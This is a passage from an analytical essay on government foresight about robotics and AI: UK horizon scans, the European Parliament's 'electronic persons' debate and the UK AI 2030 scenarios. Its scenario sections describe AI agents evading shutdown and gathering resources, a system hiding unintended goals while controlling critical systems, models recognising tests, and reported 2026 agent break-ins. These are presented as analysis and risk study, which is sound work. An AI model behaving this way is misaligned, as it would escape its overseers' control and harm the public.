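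Penders saw the largest opportunities in farming and care. Robots that spray individual plants could cut crop chemical use by 95% or more. Milking robots already worked on 2,952 Dutch farms in 2012, about 16% of the total, while British farmers had been slow to buy them. With an ageing population and a predicted shortage of nurses, there was also a case for robots that help people at home. He proposed a national research programme on robots in hospitals, care homes and home care, with the National Health Service as the customer.

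The risks were practical too. Factory robots are fast, rigid and dangerous to stand near. Robots in the home collect information, and their owners may not know who uses it. Public anger about armed robots could spread to harmless ones, and workers would want to know whether robots were there to help them or replace them. Penders also described a European project to build robots that guide firefighters through smoke. In trials, the firefighters were unwilling to give up the routines that made them feel safe. So even a robot that works may go unused, and a survey limited to when a technology will arrive can easily leave this out.

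Penders found that British robotics research was strong but rarely reached British industry, a diagnosis that has held up well. Britain had won about €60 million in European robotics funding, second only to Germany, yet used far fewer robots per worker than Germany, Sweden or Italy. In 2025 the Government Office for Science reported much the same pattern, which suggests that the problem had not been solved. Its article for the trade association techUK, *Scanning the horizon for the next technology surprise* (2025), drew on consultations with more than 40 experts. It praised the country's research and warned that the benefits depended on more firms adopting robots.

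He was also right about driverless vehicles. He named legal liability as a major obstacle and noted that most such vehicles still had a human supervisor. Taxis now carry passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel, and in 2024 the British Parliament passed a law that settles who is responsible when a car drives itself. Willetts predicted a revolution by 2033, but it has not yet happened in the home, where robots do little beyond cleaning floors and cutting grass.

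The most serious weakness of *Robotics Horizon* was that Penders left out any separate discussion of machine learning and AI, partly because another group was preparing an industrial roadmap that would cover such technologies. By 2025 the Government Office for Science saw AI as the main source of new abilities in robots. For example, a worker who cannot write code may be able to set up a robot by describing the task in ordinary language. The office added that engineers still lacked the robot-specific data and models to make full use of AI, and that language models make strange errors. Dividing the subject between two groups was reasonable in 2014, but as a result readers would not have learned from *Robotics Horizon* that the biggest change was likely to come from AI.

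### Whether the scans reached decisions

Some evidence suggests that officials used the 2006 scans. The Register reported that the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates safety at work, had cited them to support its bid for money in the next spending review. This is a modest use, since an agency seeking money has an incentive to cite anything that supports its bid.

A few years later, the UK's cross-government review of horizon scanning explained why so much of this work had little effect. The reviewers questioned officials and scanners across departments and found that scanners often set their own tasks, or took on commissions without knowing what decision the work was for. The results were usually long and poorly presented, and rarely dealt with policy. Ministers gave little time to problems that might be fifty years away or never arise.

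The robot-rights paper was short enough for any minister to read, but it had most of the other faults. It also fits the review's warning that contractors who do a whole scan need a very clear commission and may be too far from a department's daily work to produce something it can use.

The reviewers wanted the Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, to take charge of horizon scanning. Five or six heads of departments would meet regularly to discuss what the findings meant for policy. A group of directors would meet quarterly to choose what the department heads saw, and a secretariat of three or four people would keep a database to prevent duplication. The reviewers made no recommendation on scanning methods, which was consistent with their diagnosis, since it mostly concerned what happened before and after a scan. Even with these groups in place, senior readers could do little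 with a paper that wasn't tied to a decision.

In 2014 a House of Commons committee held an inquiry into government horizon scanning, and the government replied to it. By 2016 a joint team from the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science was supporting the Cabinet Secretary. By then, Civil Service Quarterly had credited a 2006 report on infectious diseases with driving investment in new diagnostic methods, and a 2014 report on the "internet of things", everyday objects with network connections, with £35 million for new technology. Neither of the robotics exercises was among its examples. A clear proposal is evidently not enough to secure funding. The two credited reports each covered one subject in full and gave a department something definite to fund, but *Robotics Horizon* was also a full report and named a programme to fund.

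### Scanning now, and the surprise of ChatGPT

The Government Office for Science now combines continuous scanning with quick, detailed studies. Its staff collect weak signals from their own reading, other departments, and experts in universities and companies. When a technology looks important, they write a rapid assessment of the evidence and what it means for government. Specialists test an idea before it goes to policymakers, which deals with one fault of the 2006 scans.

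The office also watches for "technology surprise", its term for a disruptive and unexpected development in science or technology. A surprise may come from a breakthrough, a new use or rapid adoption of existing technology, or several technologies coming together. The office's article for techUK gives as an example the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the surge of interest that followed. Since then, according to the office, the signals about AI and robotics have been "numerous and clear".

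Scanning is meant to give early warning, and there were signs to find before ChatGPT was released. OpenAI, the American company behind it, had let outside developers use a similar language model since 2020, and researchers had written about that model at length. The main surprise was how many people wanted to use such a system once they could simply type to it. Demand is hard to predict for a product that has no users yet. Scanners could still have asked in 2021 how a free version would affect schools, courts and call centres, and departments could have started work on the answers without knowing when it would appear.

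## The European Parliament's study of robots and its proposal for electronic persons

In 2015 the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group under Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, to work out what civil law rules robots would need. The committee asked the Parliament's technology assessment panel, Science and Technology Options Assessment (STOA), for a foresight study to inform the group. The study therefore had a client with a decision to make, unlike many of the British scans. The Parliament passed a resolution on robots in February 2017. Like the British robot-rights paper, the resolution became known for a single idea, that the most advanced robots might one day be "electronic persons" who pay for the damage they do.

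### Looking ahead to 2050

The study, *Ethical Aspects of Cyber-Physical Systems*, came out in mid-2016 and covered the period up to 2050. Cyber-physical systems are networked computers, robots and AI that interact with the physical world, so the term covers driverless cars and power grids as well as machines that look like robots. *How will robots change our lives?*, by Parliament staff members van Woensel, Kurrer and Kritikos (2016), describes how the study worked.

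The study began with a technical horizon scan. Specialists wrote briefing papers on seven areas: disability and daily life, health care, farming and food, manufacturing, energy and other critical infrastructure, transport, and security. *CPS for community security and safety* (Henshaw and van Barneveld, 2016) covered security. Each paper described technical trends and their possible effects on society, the economy, the environment, politics and law.

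Technical experts and social scientists then considered "soft impacts", meaning effects, such as those on habits and relationships, that are harder to measure than injuries or costs. They held a workshop in Brussels in January 2016 to imagine such effects, and another on scenarios five weeks later. Maastricht University's *STOA, European Parliament* lists the first as a "360 degrees envisioning workshop".

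The last phase was "legal backcasting", which starts from a possible future and works back to the laws that legislators would have to change. STOA published the results as a briefing on seven policy areas. For each area it listed the issues, the parliamentary committees responsible and the EU laws that might need review. An accident in a driverless car, for example, would concern the committees on transport and legal affairs. This step, which most foresight exercises leave out, helps politicians know which part of a study to read.

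The findings were fairly general. Driverless cars could save fuel and time and make travel safer, but van Woensel and colleagues asked who would be responsible if one crashed while taking an unaccompanied child to school. They concluded that connected, autonomous machines raised questions of liability, data ownership and privacy, and that safety rules needed updating for robots that work close to people. These conclusions could have been reached in 2016 without looking ahead to 2050. According to the summary published with Henshaw and van Barneveld's chapter, many effects are hard to address in law because people disagree about whether the effects are harmful, who should answer for them and whether they are a public matter.

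### What the Parliament asked for

Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can normally propose EU laws, but the Parliament can ask it to. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) asked for a directive on developments in robotics and AI foreseeable over the next 10 to 15 years, starting with liability. It also asked the Commission to consider an EU agency for robotics and AI, and called for a register of advanced robots and a "black box" in each to record its decisions. Members noted that AI might surpass human intellect in the long run, called for research into long-term risks and opportunities, and said that people must control intelligent machines at all times.

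The Parliament feared that as robots became more autonomous, existing liability rules would leave more victims with nobody to claim from. Suppose a robot in a care home learns from experience to take a shorter route at night and knocks over a resident. The maker sold it in good order, the home followed the instructions, and nobody could have predicted the new route. Under the EU's product liability directive of 1985, the resident would have to prove that the robot had a defect and that the defect caused the injury. A negligence claim would require somebody who could have foreseen and prevented the accident.

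The Parliament gave the Commission a list of possible solutions to study. Owners or producers might have to buy insurance, as drivers do. A fund could pay when there was no insurance, and contributors might have their liability capped. A registration number could link each robot to its fund, so anyone the robot injured would know where to claim.

The last item on the list, paragraph 59(f), was "creating a specific legal status for robots in the long run". Under it, "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots" would have "the status of electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The status might also apply whenever robots "make autonomous decisions or otherwise interact with third parties independently".

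The Parliament's proposal for electronic persons was weaker than much of the later debate suggested. The Parliament asked the Commission to analyse the idea, and in the same resolution said that for now responsibility must lie with a human. An annex setting out what the new law should contain included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, but not electronic persons.

### How far the study shaped the resolution

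The resolution cites the STOA study in its opening lines. It also credits STOA's foresight staff with helping to draw up the annexed charter on robotics. The charter contains codes of conduct for engineers and research ethics committees, and model licences for designers and users.

There is no such evidence that the study influenced the proposal for electronic persons. The idea was already in Delvaux (2016), *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules*, dated 31 May, a month before the Parliament's staff announced the study. The workshops were over by then, so Delvaux may have heard early results. But van Woensel and colleagues do not mention electronic persons in their account of the conclusions, and they offered the study as a tool for committees preparing opinions on her draft. The study may have affected the wording elsewhere. The draft included a request for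 a definition of "smart autonomous robots", and the final text added a request for one of "cyber physical systems".

The committee had also commissioned a legal study of the draft from Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois. In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (2016), completed in October, she called the idea of legal personality for robots "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate". She quotes much of the draft, so readers can see what changed before the vote.

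| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| When robots might get the status | No time given | "In the long run" |
| What the status would include | "Specific rights and obligations" | Responsibility for damage |
| Effect of a robot's greater autonomy | Less responsibility for other parties | More responsibility for whoever trained it |
| Basis of liability | Strict liability, which requires no proof of fault | Commission to choose between strict liability and liability for whoever could best reduce the risk |
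| Self-aware robots | Mentioned as a possibility | Not mentioned |

The third change matters most for victims, because under the draft a company could have reduced its responsibility by making its robots more autonomous. Several of the changes address objections that Nevejans had raised, although six other committees also gave opinions and any of them could have asked for the same changes. The text kept electronic persons, against her main recommendation.

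### The open letter of 2018

Nevejans (2018) explained in *AI and Robotics* that she had written an open letter because she feared the Commission would adopt the idea of electronic persons in its first communication on AI, which it was then preparing. More than 150 experts from 14 EU countries had signed the letter by 12 April, according to MIT Technology Review's *Europeans are arguing over whether robots should have rights* (2018), and 257 people had signed by June. The signatories wanted EU rules on robots. Digital Watch's *AI experts concerned about the idea of granting legal status to robots* reports that they asked legislators to consider the effects "without haste or bias".

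The letter's signatories first argued that supporters of electronic persons wrongly assumed nobody could prove who was liable for damage by a robot that learns. They thought this assumption overestimated even the most advanced robots and came from a view "distorted by science fiction and a few recent sensational press announcements", as quoted by Euronews (2018). Two researchers at a Utrecht University seminar agreed that it was still possible to trace the human contribution to what a robot did. RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), by a participant who signed the letter after the seminar, adds that the Parliament's definition of autonomy was too loose because it relied on the ability to take decisions, which even a simple program that follows a few fixed rules could be said to have.

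This was a fair criticism of the robots of 2018. It is weaker now, because developers often cannot explain why a modern AI system produced a particular output. But even without a full explanation, a court can hold a maker liable if the product was less safe than people were entitled to expect.

The signatories' second argument was that none of the existing models of legal personality would fit. UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* reproduces the letter in translation, with three models:

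- If a robot had the status of a human being, it would acquire human rights, such as dignity, pay and citizenship, which would conflict with the rights of people.
- If it had the status of a company, there would have to be people behind it to represent and direct it, and the signatories said that a robot has no such people.
- If it had the status of a trust, in which one party manages property for another, a human trustee would still be responsible in the end. Trusts are also complicated and would not settle who was liable.

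Nevejans had made the second point more fully in 2016. She argued that if a person stands behind the robot, the new status is a complicated way of reaching that person. If nobody does, the law would be treating a machine without feelings or a will as an actor, which she thought would remain impossible for a long time. She also asked why anyone would buy a farm robot that could demand leave.

A third objection, reported by MIT Technology Review, was that manufacturers would escape responsibility. If a manufacturer could give each robot its own legal status and €10,000, a person who suffered €1 million of damage might recover only 1% of it. This is the most serious objection, but it also applies to the Parliament's proposal to cap the liability of anyone who paid into a fund, if the fund was too small.

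### The defence of a limited status

In an interview that the Parliament published in 2017, Delvaux described a limited status like the one companies have, at least for compensation, and said it was not for the near future. Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* presents the report as an attempt to open a debate on liability that did not claim electronic personality was the best solution.

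Giving robots a legal status would not have to mean giving them human rights. A company can own property and be sued, but it can't vote or marry. The Parliament had removed the draft's mention of "specific rights" before the vote, so the letter's warning about pay and citizenship fitted the draft better than the final text. Nevejans herself had recognised that the proposal did not depend on robots being conscious and had the practical aim of making them liable.

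Defenders could also say that the status would give victims a single defendant. The injured resident could claim against the robot without first finding out whether the maker, the programmer or the care home was at fault. That would be an advantage, but somebody would have to put money into the robot's account, and the resident's compensation would depend on how much was there. Compulsory insurance linked to a registration number would serve the same purpose, and the Parliament had proposed both insurance and registration. The signatories were therefore right that electronic persons were unnecessary for liability, even though part of their letter attacked a broader proposal than the one the Parliament had made.

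There was also some doubt about whether the EU could create the status. Sybe de Vries told the Utrecht seminar that the EU might rely on its power to harmonise rules for the single market, but that an entirely new civil law regime for robots would be hard to achieve.

### What became law

The Commission never proposed electronic persons, and the Parliament dropped the idea in October 2020, when it passed a resolution stating that AI systems have no legal personality. The Parliament instead called for strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems.

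In September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives on liability. The first, which became law in 2024, replaced the product liability rules of 1985 and treats software, including AI, as a product. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after sale, which is the difficulty in the care-home case. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. The Parliament was therefore right in 2017 that victims would struggle to prove their claims, and legislators found a remedy that keeps companies responsible.

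These rules do not yet apply. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write them into national law, and the rules cover only products put on the market after that date. A resident injured by a robot that the home bought in October 2026 would still have to rely on the old rules.

The second proposal, the AI liability directive, covered claims that someone was at fault, such as an employer who carelessly used a biased program to reject job applicants. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that the fault caused the harmful output. The Commission saw no prospect of agreement and withdrew the proposal in 2025, so these claims still depend mainly on the laws of 27 countries.

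The AI Act of 2024 aims to prevent harm, not to compensate victims. It bans some uses of AI and requires makers of high-risk systems to keep logs, allow for human oversight and, in many cases, register their systems in an EU database. The Parliament had asked for similar measures in 2017, but many other proposals came in between, so the similarity is weak evidence that the Parliament influenced the Act. The bans have applied since February 2025, but in 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028.

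Several of Parliament's 2017 requests have no real equivalent. The EU has no general compulsory insurance or compensation fund for robots, and no separate agency, though an AI Office within the Commission does some of the work such an agency would do. Parliament also demanded that people always be able to reduce an AI system's computations to a form they can understand. This was unrealistic, since researchers can still do so only for parts of large models.

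The resolution also focused on the wrong kind of machine, because its definition of a smart robot required "at least a minor physical support", which excludes a program such as ChatGPT. STOA had likewise studied systems that act on the physical world. Parliament and STOA both recognised that machines able to learn would create problems for existing law, but the first AI to reach hundreds of millions of people was software without a physical form.

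In June 2026 the Parliament's president and group leaders received another request about how the Parliament should organise its work on AI and robotics. *Request for the Establishment of a Standing Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls for a permanent parliamentary committee on both and describes their growth as exponential.

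## The British AI scenarios for 2030

The European Parliament wrote its 2017 requests with physical robots in mind. By 2023 the AI that most concerned governments was software such as ChatGPT, and Britain was about to host an international summit on AI safety. Between April and September that year, the Government Office for Science asked experts what the most capable systems might do by 2030 and turned their answers into five scenarios. Short versions appeared in its October 2023 report *Future risks of frontier AI*. The full account, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), went online in April 2025. The office published a new set in June 2026 because so much had changed in less than three years.

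### From 32 possible futures to five

The office listed 27 uncertainties about AI and grouped them into five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and can access it, how safe it is, how much people and businesses use it, and how well countries cooperate. It then described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each in 2030. At the low end of capability, AI would respond only when a person called on it. At the high end, an early form of AGI would match or exceed humans at most cognitive tasks, act without human input and improve itself.

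Five uncertainties with two possible outcomes each give 32 possible futures. To reduce the number, the office used morphological analysis, which breaks a problem into its main uncertainties and checks which outcomes could occur together. The team compared each outcome with every other and removed combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent.

Five uncertainties form ten pairs, and each pair has four combinations of outcomes, so the experts have 40 combinations to judge. Suppose they decide that AI which anyone can download and alter could never be reliably safe. That removes eight of the 32 futures, because the other three uncertainties can still turn out in 2 × 2 × 2 ways, and leaves 24. Suppose they also decide that such open AI would never come into heavy use. That rules out eight futures too, but the first judgement already removed four of them, so 20 remain.

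The office's real exercise left 13 futures, a result that as few as four exclusions could produce. If the experts in the example also ruled out both heavy use of weak AI and weak AI in a world where countries do not cooperate, exactly 13 of the 32 futures would remain. These exclusions are invented, but they show how much the result can depend on a few opinions. Checking outcomes in pairs also misses any three that conflict only when all three occur together.

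Experts then voted to choose five diverse and interesting scenarios from the 13, so being chosen doesn't mean a scenario is likely. The office put back some of the detail it had removed and scored each scenario from 1 to 5.

| Score in 2023 | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Unpredictable Advanced AI | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
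| Openness of access | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Level of use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Cooperation between countries | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In Unpredictable Advanced AI, independent developers combine existing tools into powerful agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, narrower systems owned by big companies replace workers in several industries, and some of these systems control robots and vehicles. In the "Wild West" scenario, criminals and hostile states exploit a crowded market of moderately capable systems. In the Knife's Edge scenario, a company sells something it calls AGI, and evaluators can't tell whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. In AI Disappoints, progress is slow and investors move on to fusion energy and quantum computing.

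The published numbers of experts differ because they cover different work. The October 2023 paper credits over 50 experts with contributing to the whole paper, and over 30 from industry and academia with helping on the scenarios, along with government departments. The full account counts over 70 for both publications together, including department staff and reviewers of later drafts. The 2026 publication repeats the figure of 70 for the original scenarios. The office admits that it worked quickly to be ready for the summit and may have missed some evidence.

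### How the 2023 work has held up

The UK government's 2023 companion paper, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, is easier to check than the scenarios because it looked only about two years ahead and gave odds for many of its claims. It covered AI that creates text, images and other content. On its probability scale, "highly unlikely" means a 10–20% chance, "unlikely" means 25–35% and "almost certain" means 95–100%. The 2006 robot-rights paper gave only a star rating, without tying the stars to numbers.

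Most of the forecasts that can be checked were right. The scenarios report rated a slowdown in AI progress by 2025 as unlikely, and progress did not slow. It rated open-source models as highly unlikely to overtake the leading commercial ones, and by 2026 open models typically trailed closed ones by about three months. It also rated AI as unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025. That forecast was only just correct, because in 2025 the American AI company Anthropic reported a Chinese espionage campaign in which AI had done 80–90% of the work.

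The paper did less well on harms that involve no attacker. It does not mention people who turn to AI for friendship or emotional support, although by 2026 there had been several prominent cases of harm to such users. It did predict that unanticipated risks would "almost certainly" appear, but such a forecast is almost impossible to get wrong. Other claims used words like "could" and gave no probabilities, including one that synthetic media might make up a large proportion of online content by 2026.

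The scenarios can't be fully judged until 2030, but parts of them are already out of date. AI Disappoints has held up worst. It describes AI systems that still struggle with multi-step tasks in 2030, but by early 2026 the best systems could finish some programming tasks that take a person hours, according to measurements by the research organisation METR. The low end of the original capability scale, AI that only responds when called on, was also out of date by then. Half of the 32 original combinations had assumed that level of capability.

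The AI Disappoints scenario looks more accurate about businesses. Only about one in four British firms used AI in 2026, and in those that did, fewer than a third of employees used it. As in the "Wild West" scenario, advanced systems from authoritarian states have found a market. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and cheap model in January 2025, and China has since taken the lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Bengio and colleagues found that the problem in the Knife's Edge scenario, that a model may recognise a test, also appeared early.

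The office was less successful at predicting who would do what. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, independent developers produce the first powerful agents, but in reality the leading companies did. The October 2023 paper suggested that Amazon and Apple might join those companies within about 18 months. The office's 2026 list of the main developers included neither, but it included three Chinese companies that the 2023 paper had not mentioned. The same paper cited an estimate that demand for high-quality language data would exceed supply by 2026. The office now says that public human-written text may run out before 2030, so the expected date of the shortage has moved later, as some of Japan's expected dates did.

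### The revision of June 2026

The Government Office for Science wrote *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) with the science and technology department and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The new set has six critical uncertainties because reviewers pointed out that the 2023 set had mixed up how widely people use AI with how it affects their jobs. The effect on jobs is now a separate uncertainty called "labour displacement". Each uncertainty has a five-point scale that covers the plausible range for 2030.

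The office says it used the same methodology as before, but it describes only the 2023 elimination and reports no new elimination or vote. A new elimination would have started with 64 combinations if it used only the two extremes of each of the six uncertainties, or 15,625 if it used every point on the new scales. Ruling out one pair of outcomes would remove 16 of the 64. For the revision, the office mentions a review of the uncertainties, new evidence, workshops with 13 government bodies and comments from outside experts, 16 of whom it names. Four of the futures are rewritten versions of old ones and the fifth is new, so the team probably did not run the elimination again.

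Repeating the elimination step might have changed the set of scenarios. In 2023 experts thought that heavy use of AI fitted best with safe AI, since people and businesses would avoid systems they did not trust. None of the five scenarios combined heavy use with unsafe AI. One of the new futures, Take-Off, combines them because an arms race drives governments and companies to adopt AI before it is safe. That future is quite believable, but a team that kept to the experts' earlier view could have eliminated it.

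| 2026 future | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score can describe a bad outcome. A 5 for labour displacement, for example, means that AI replaces large numbers of workers. The 3 for distribution in Slow Burn comes from the narrative; an annex gives it as 2. The scores are not comparable with those of 2023, because a capability score of 1 now describes AI that writes nearly all computer code and outperforms experts at cybersecurity, which would have been well above the bottom of the old scale. The office sorts the five scenarios by whether AI progress is slower than recent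 trends, in line with them, or much faster. The OECD uses similar trajectories.

**Slow Burn.** Progress slows after 2028 because of limits in computing power, data and current AI designs. A fall in AI share prices slows growth for a time but doesn't cause a recession. AI helps to discover drugs and to find security flaws before attackers do, and few people outside junior office jobs lose work. But hostile states use it to hold persuasive conversations with voters before elections, and many young people depend on AI companions. The office warns that a lull could leave institutions unprepared for a later breakthrough.

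In **Open Frontier**, AI is no more capable than in Slow Burn, but open-weight systems have nearly caught up with closed ones. British firms can adapt good AI cheaply and depend less on the United States. Criminals get the same tools, and AI can run hacking campaigns that last for weeks. Operators occasionally lose control of systems, which then gather resources and evade shutdown. Much of the world comes to rely on Chinese technology.

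In the **Augmented Growth** scenario, AI can do most of what a remote worker could do, including projects that take an experienced person a month. People still supervise most tasks, new jobs appear and health care improves. The economy might grow by as much as a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9% a year. Most of the drawbacks develop slowly. Workers lose skills and cannot cope when the systems fail, data centres run short of power, and no country can be sure that others are obeying the shared safety rules.

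**Transformation Economy.** AI has the same abilities as in Augmented Growth, but two American companies control nearly the whole market and employers mostly use it to replace staff. Only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. Public services improve and science advances, yet British growth falls because the unemployed spend less and the profits go abroad. The comparison with Augmented Growth is the most useful in the set because it shows how much the results for ordinary people could depend on ownership and employers' choices, even when the technology is the same.

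In the **Take-Off** scenario, AI systems automate AI research, and from 2029 they outperform experts at almost all cognitive tasks. Decades of scientific progress happen in a few years, and the economy grows as fast as it did after the Second World War. The leading system has picked up goals in training that its makers did not intend. It hides these goals and already controls critical systems. Rivalry between the United States and China leads officials to dismiss the warnings. The office says that in the most extreme case this could threaten human existence in the 2030s.

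The scenarios describe robots in only a few sentences, and the robots' abilities depend on the pace of AI progress. In the two slow futures, robots do precise, repetitive jobs in controlled places such as factories. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, they can work around people and adapt to changing conditions, though few do so outside industry. In Take-Off, they handle complex tasks in many industries. The office thinks large-scale automation of physical work will come later than that of office work, but will become increasingly likely by 2040 in the faster futures.

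This treatment is too thin for a department that plans care homes or transport. Driverless taxis already operate on public roads, so the robots in the two slow futures seem less capable than some machines in use today. Robots may also advance at a different pace from software, because they depend on batteries, motors, prices and liability law. The scenarios tie robots to general AI capability, so none of them shows AI software stalling while cheap robots spread, or the reverse. Adding robotics as a seventh critical uncertainty would have fixed this but made the exercise more complicated.

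### An early test from the agent incidents

In the summer of 2026, weeks after the new scenarios were published, AI companies disclosed that agents under test had entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission. The disclosures gave readers an early chance to check whether the scenarios included similar events and would have helped anyone prepare for them.

The office wrote that AI systems operating outside human control could do significant harm even without dramatic gains in capability, and it included rogue agents in Open Frontier, one of the two scenarios with the weakest AI. A department that took this seriously would have started assessing how its own networks would cope with such agents before AI became superhuman.

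The details were less helpful. The rogue systems in Open Frontier appear in a world of open-weight models that are hard to monitor, while the agents in 2026 belonged to leading companies that were testing them. An official who used that scenario to decide where to look would probably have watched the wrong developers. The timing was also wrong, since the narratives describe 2030 but agents were breaking into outside systems within weeks of publication.

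The 2026 incidents could be a first step towards Take-Off, but they fit other scenarios too. In Take-Off, people dismiss the warning signs, while in Augmented Growth, dangerous incidents push companies and governments to make AI safer and agree on international standards. After the incidents, companies published investigations and paused some of their work, which looks more like Augmented Growth, though the commercial race continued. Break-ins alone don't show that a system has hidden long-term goals. What governments and companies do over the next year or two will be better evidence of which way things are going.

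### Leaving out the British government

Both sets leave out any new action by the British government so that departments can use them to test policies. If a scenario already contained a new law against AI-enabled fraud, for example, a department could not use it to see what difference such a law would make. In the first set, however, the office called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030.

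In 2023 this choice also made the futures gloomier. Most of the experts thought a good outcome would need government action, so the office excluded any largely favourable scenario. It then hired a research company, Thinks, to discuss the five scenarios with members of the public, who put safety first and found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities. They were likely to react that way after being given five troubled futures. The office added Augmented Growth in 2026 partly to improve the balance.

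The new set doesn't strictly follow the rule. In Augmented Growth, the countries that agree on safety standards include the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which Britain belongs, so British officials must have helped to negotiate them. Public services also improve greatly, which would be hard without decisions by ministers. In Transformation Economy, there are mass protests and AI is the decisive issue in politics, yet the British government does nothing new. Assuming this is reasonable for testing a policy, but it makes the scenarios a poor guide to what will happen to Britain, because a government facing mass unemployment would respond, well or badly.

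### A policy tested in all five futures

The office recommends stress-testing each policy by asking what would help or hinder it in each future, who would gain or lose, and what officials should start, stop or change today. In an invented example that uses conditions from the office's narratives, a department that pays welfare benefits wants AI agents to decide most claims by 2030. It plans to sign a ten-year contract with one leading American company and cut its caseworkers from 10,000 to 3,000.

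In Slow Burn, the agents can process routine forms, but they still need people to step in and are poor at sensitive judgements. The department has let too many caseworkers go and is tied to an old price while competition makes AI cheaper. In Open Frontier, a cheaper open-weight system could have done the job. Cyberattacks and rogue agents also interrupt services, and 3,000 people cannot pay everyone by hand.

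The plan works best in Augmented Growth, though the department has to compete for scarce computing power and the remaining staff gradually forget how to decide claims. In Transformation Economy, the agents are just as good, but unemployment leads to far more claims while income tax receipts fall. The supplier has only one serious rival, so it can set its own price when the contract ends. In Take-Off, the agents rarely make mistakes, and the caseworkers approve decisions they no longer understand. A system with hidden goals may control payments to millions of people, and the department has no way to take the work back.

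A better plan would use three-year contracts with a right to change supplier. The department would cut jobs in stages, and only after the agents' measured error rate had stayed low for a year. It would keep enough trained people to pay urgent claims by hand, and they would practise this every year. In Augmented Growth, this plan costs more than the original and adds little benefit. It does much better in Slow Burn, Open Frontier and Transformation Economy. In Take-Off it helps only a little, because no benefits policy can solve the problem in that scenario. Officials then have to decide whether the protection is worth the extra cost. They can use a formal rule such as minimax regret, which chooses the plan with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best plan for each scenario.

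The office also suggests testing plans against sudden shocks, such as a policy that fails, a trend that stops, or an event nobody expected. The benefits department, for example, could usefully plan for the supplier withdrawing its system at a week's notice. That could happen in any of the five futures, so officials can rehearse it without agreeing on which one is coming.

### What departments have done with the scenarios

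According to the Government Office for Science, departments across government have used the scenarios to test policies, and the scenarios are in regular demand. Its one detailed example is from the Department of Health and Social Care, where officials adapted the scenarios to ask whether the health system could deploy AI widely, whether it would become locked into one supplier's platform, and whether Britain should build AI or buy it. They looked at the effects on patients, staff, social care and equality in each scenario. They then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry, and used the answers to revise the scenarios.

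The published account describes the method but not the results, so readers can't tell whether any health policy changed. It is still better evidence that a scan was used than exists for most British scans, because a department with decisions to make assigned its own staff to the work.

The health officials used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and left out both scenarios in which progress slows. They reasoned that advanced AI will exist in any case, and that the open question is how the British health system will use it, govern it and gain from it. This was probably a mistake, because their test can't show which plans would fail if progress slows. For example, if the service trained fewer radiologists because it expected AI to read most scans, that plan would be most likely to fail in Slow Burn, where hospitals hesitate to use AI and the technology still needs people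 to step in.

### Whether the scenarios should have probabilities

The office says that estimating the likelihood of each future is outside the scope of its work, and there are good reasons to avoid such estimates. The experts it consulted in 2023 gave dates for a first AGI that ranged from 2025 to 2070, and some thought it would never come. An average of those dates would look far more precise than the experts' knowledge justifies. According to the October 2023 paper, numerical forecasts also often overestimate or underestimate technological progress and can omit factors such as law and public acceptance. A minister told that Take-Off had a 5% chance might ignore it, even though a 5% chance of losing control of critical systems would justify a good deal of preparation.

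But officials have limited time and money, so they will weigh the futures somehow. The health department in effect gave the two slow futures no weight. Other readers may see that two of the five futures involve a slowdown and assume that the chance of one is about 40%, which nobody has claimed.

The office also judges likelihood without numbers. In one of its main findings, it expects a few companies to keep dominating frontier AI up to 2030. If so, the Open Frontier scenario, in which many companies and countries compete at the frontier, is less likely than the others in at least one important respect, which the table of scores does not show.

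Probabilities for whole scenarios would be of little use, since none of the five will come true in every detail. Asking experts about a few separate events that matter to many departments would make more sense. The experts could estimate, for example, the chance that by the end of 2028 AI agents will regularly complete office projects that take a person a month, or that the best open-weight model will be less than three months behind the best closed one. The office could publish the full range of answers beside the scenarios.

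The British government's forecast to 2025 used a published scale and looked only a short way ahead. Officials can now check it claim by claim and learn from what it missed. Governments would still need scenarios alongside such forecasts, to cover the longer term and surprises that no one thought to ask about.

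## AI in the British national risk assessments

The Government Office for Science declines to put probabilities on its AI scenarios, but emergency planners in the Cabinet Office must give every entry in the National Risk Register a likelihood. The register is the government's public list of the most serious emergencies that could hit Britain in the next few years. Long-term AI risk fits the register's format badly, so in 2025 the government covered it in a separate document that uses no probabilities. That document left out loss of control over AI, and people now disagree about whether that risk belongs in the register.

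### How the register works

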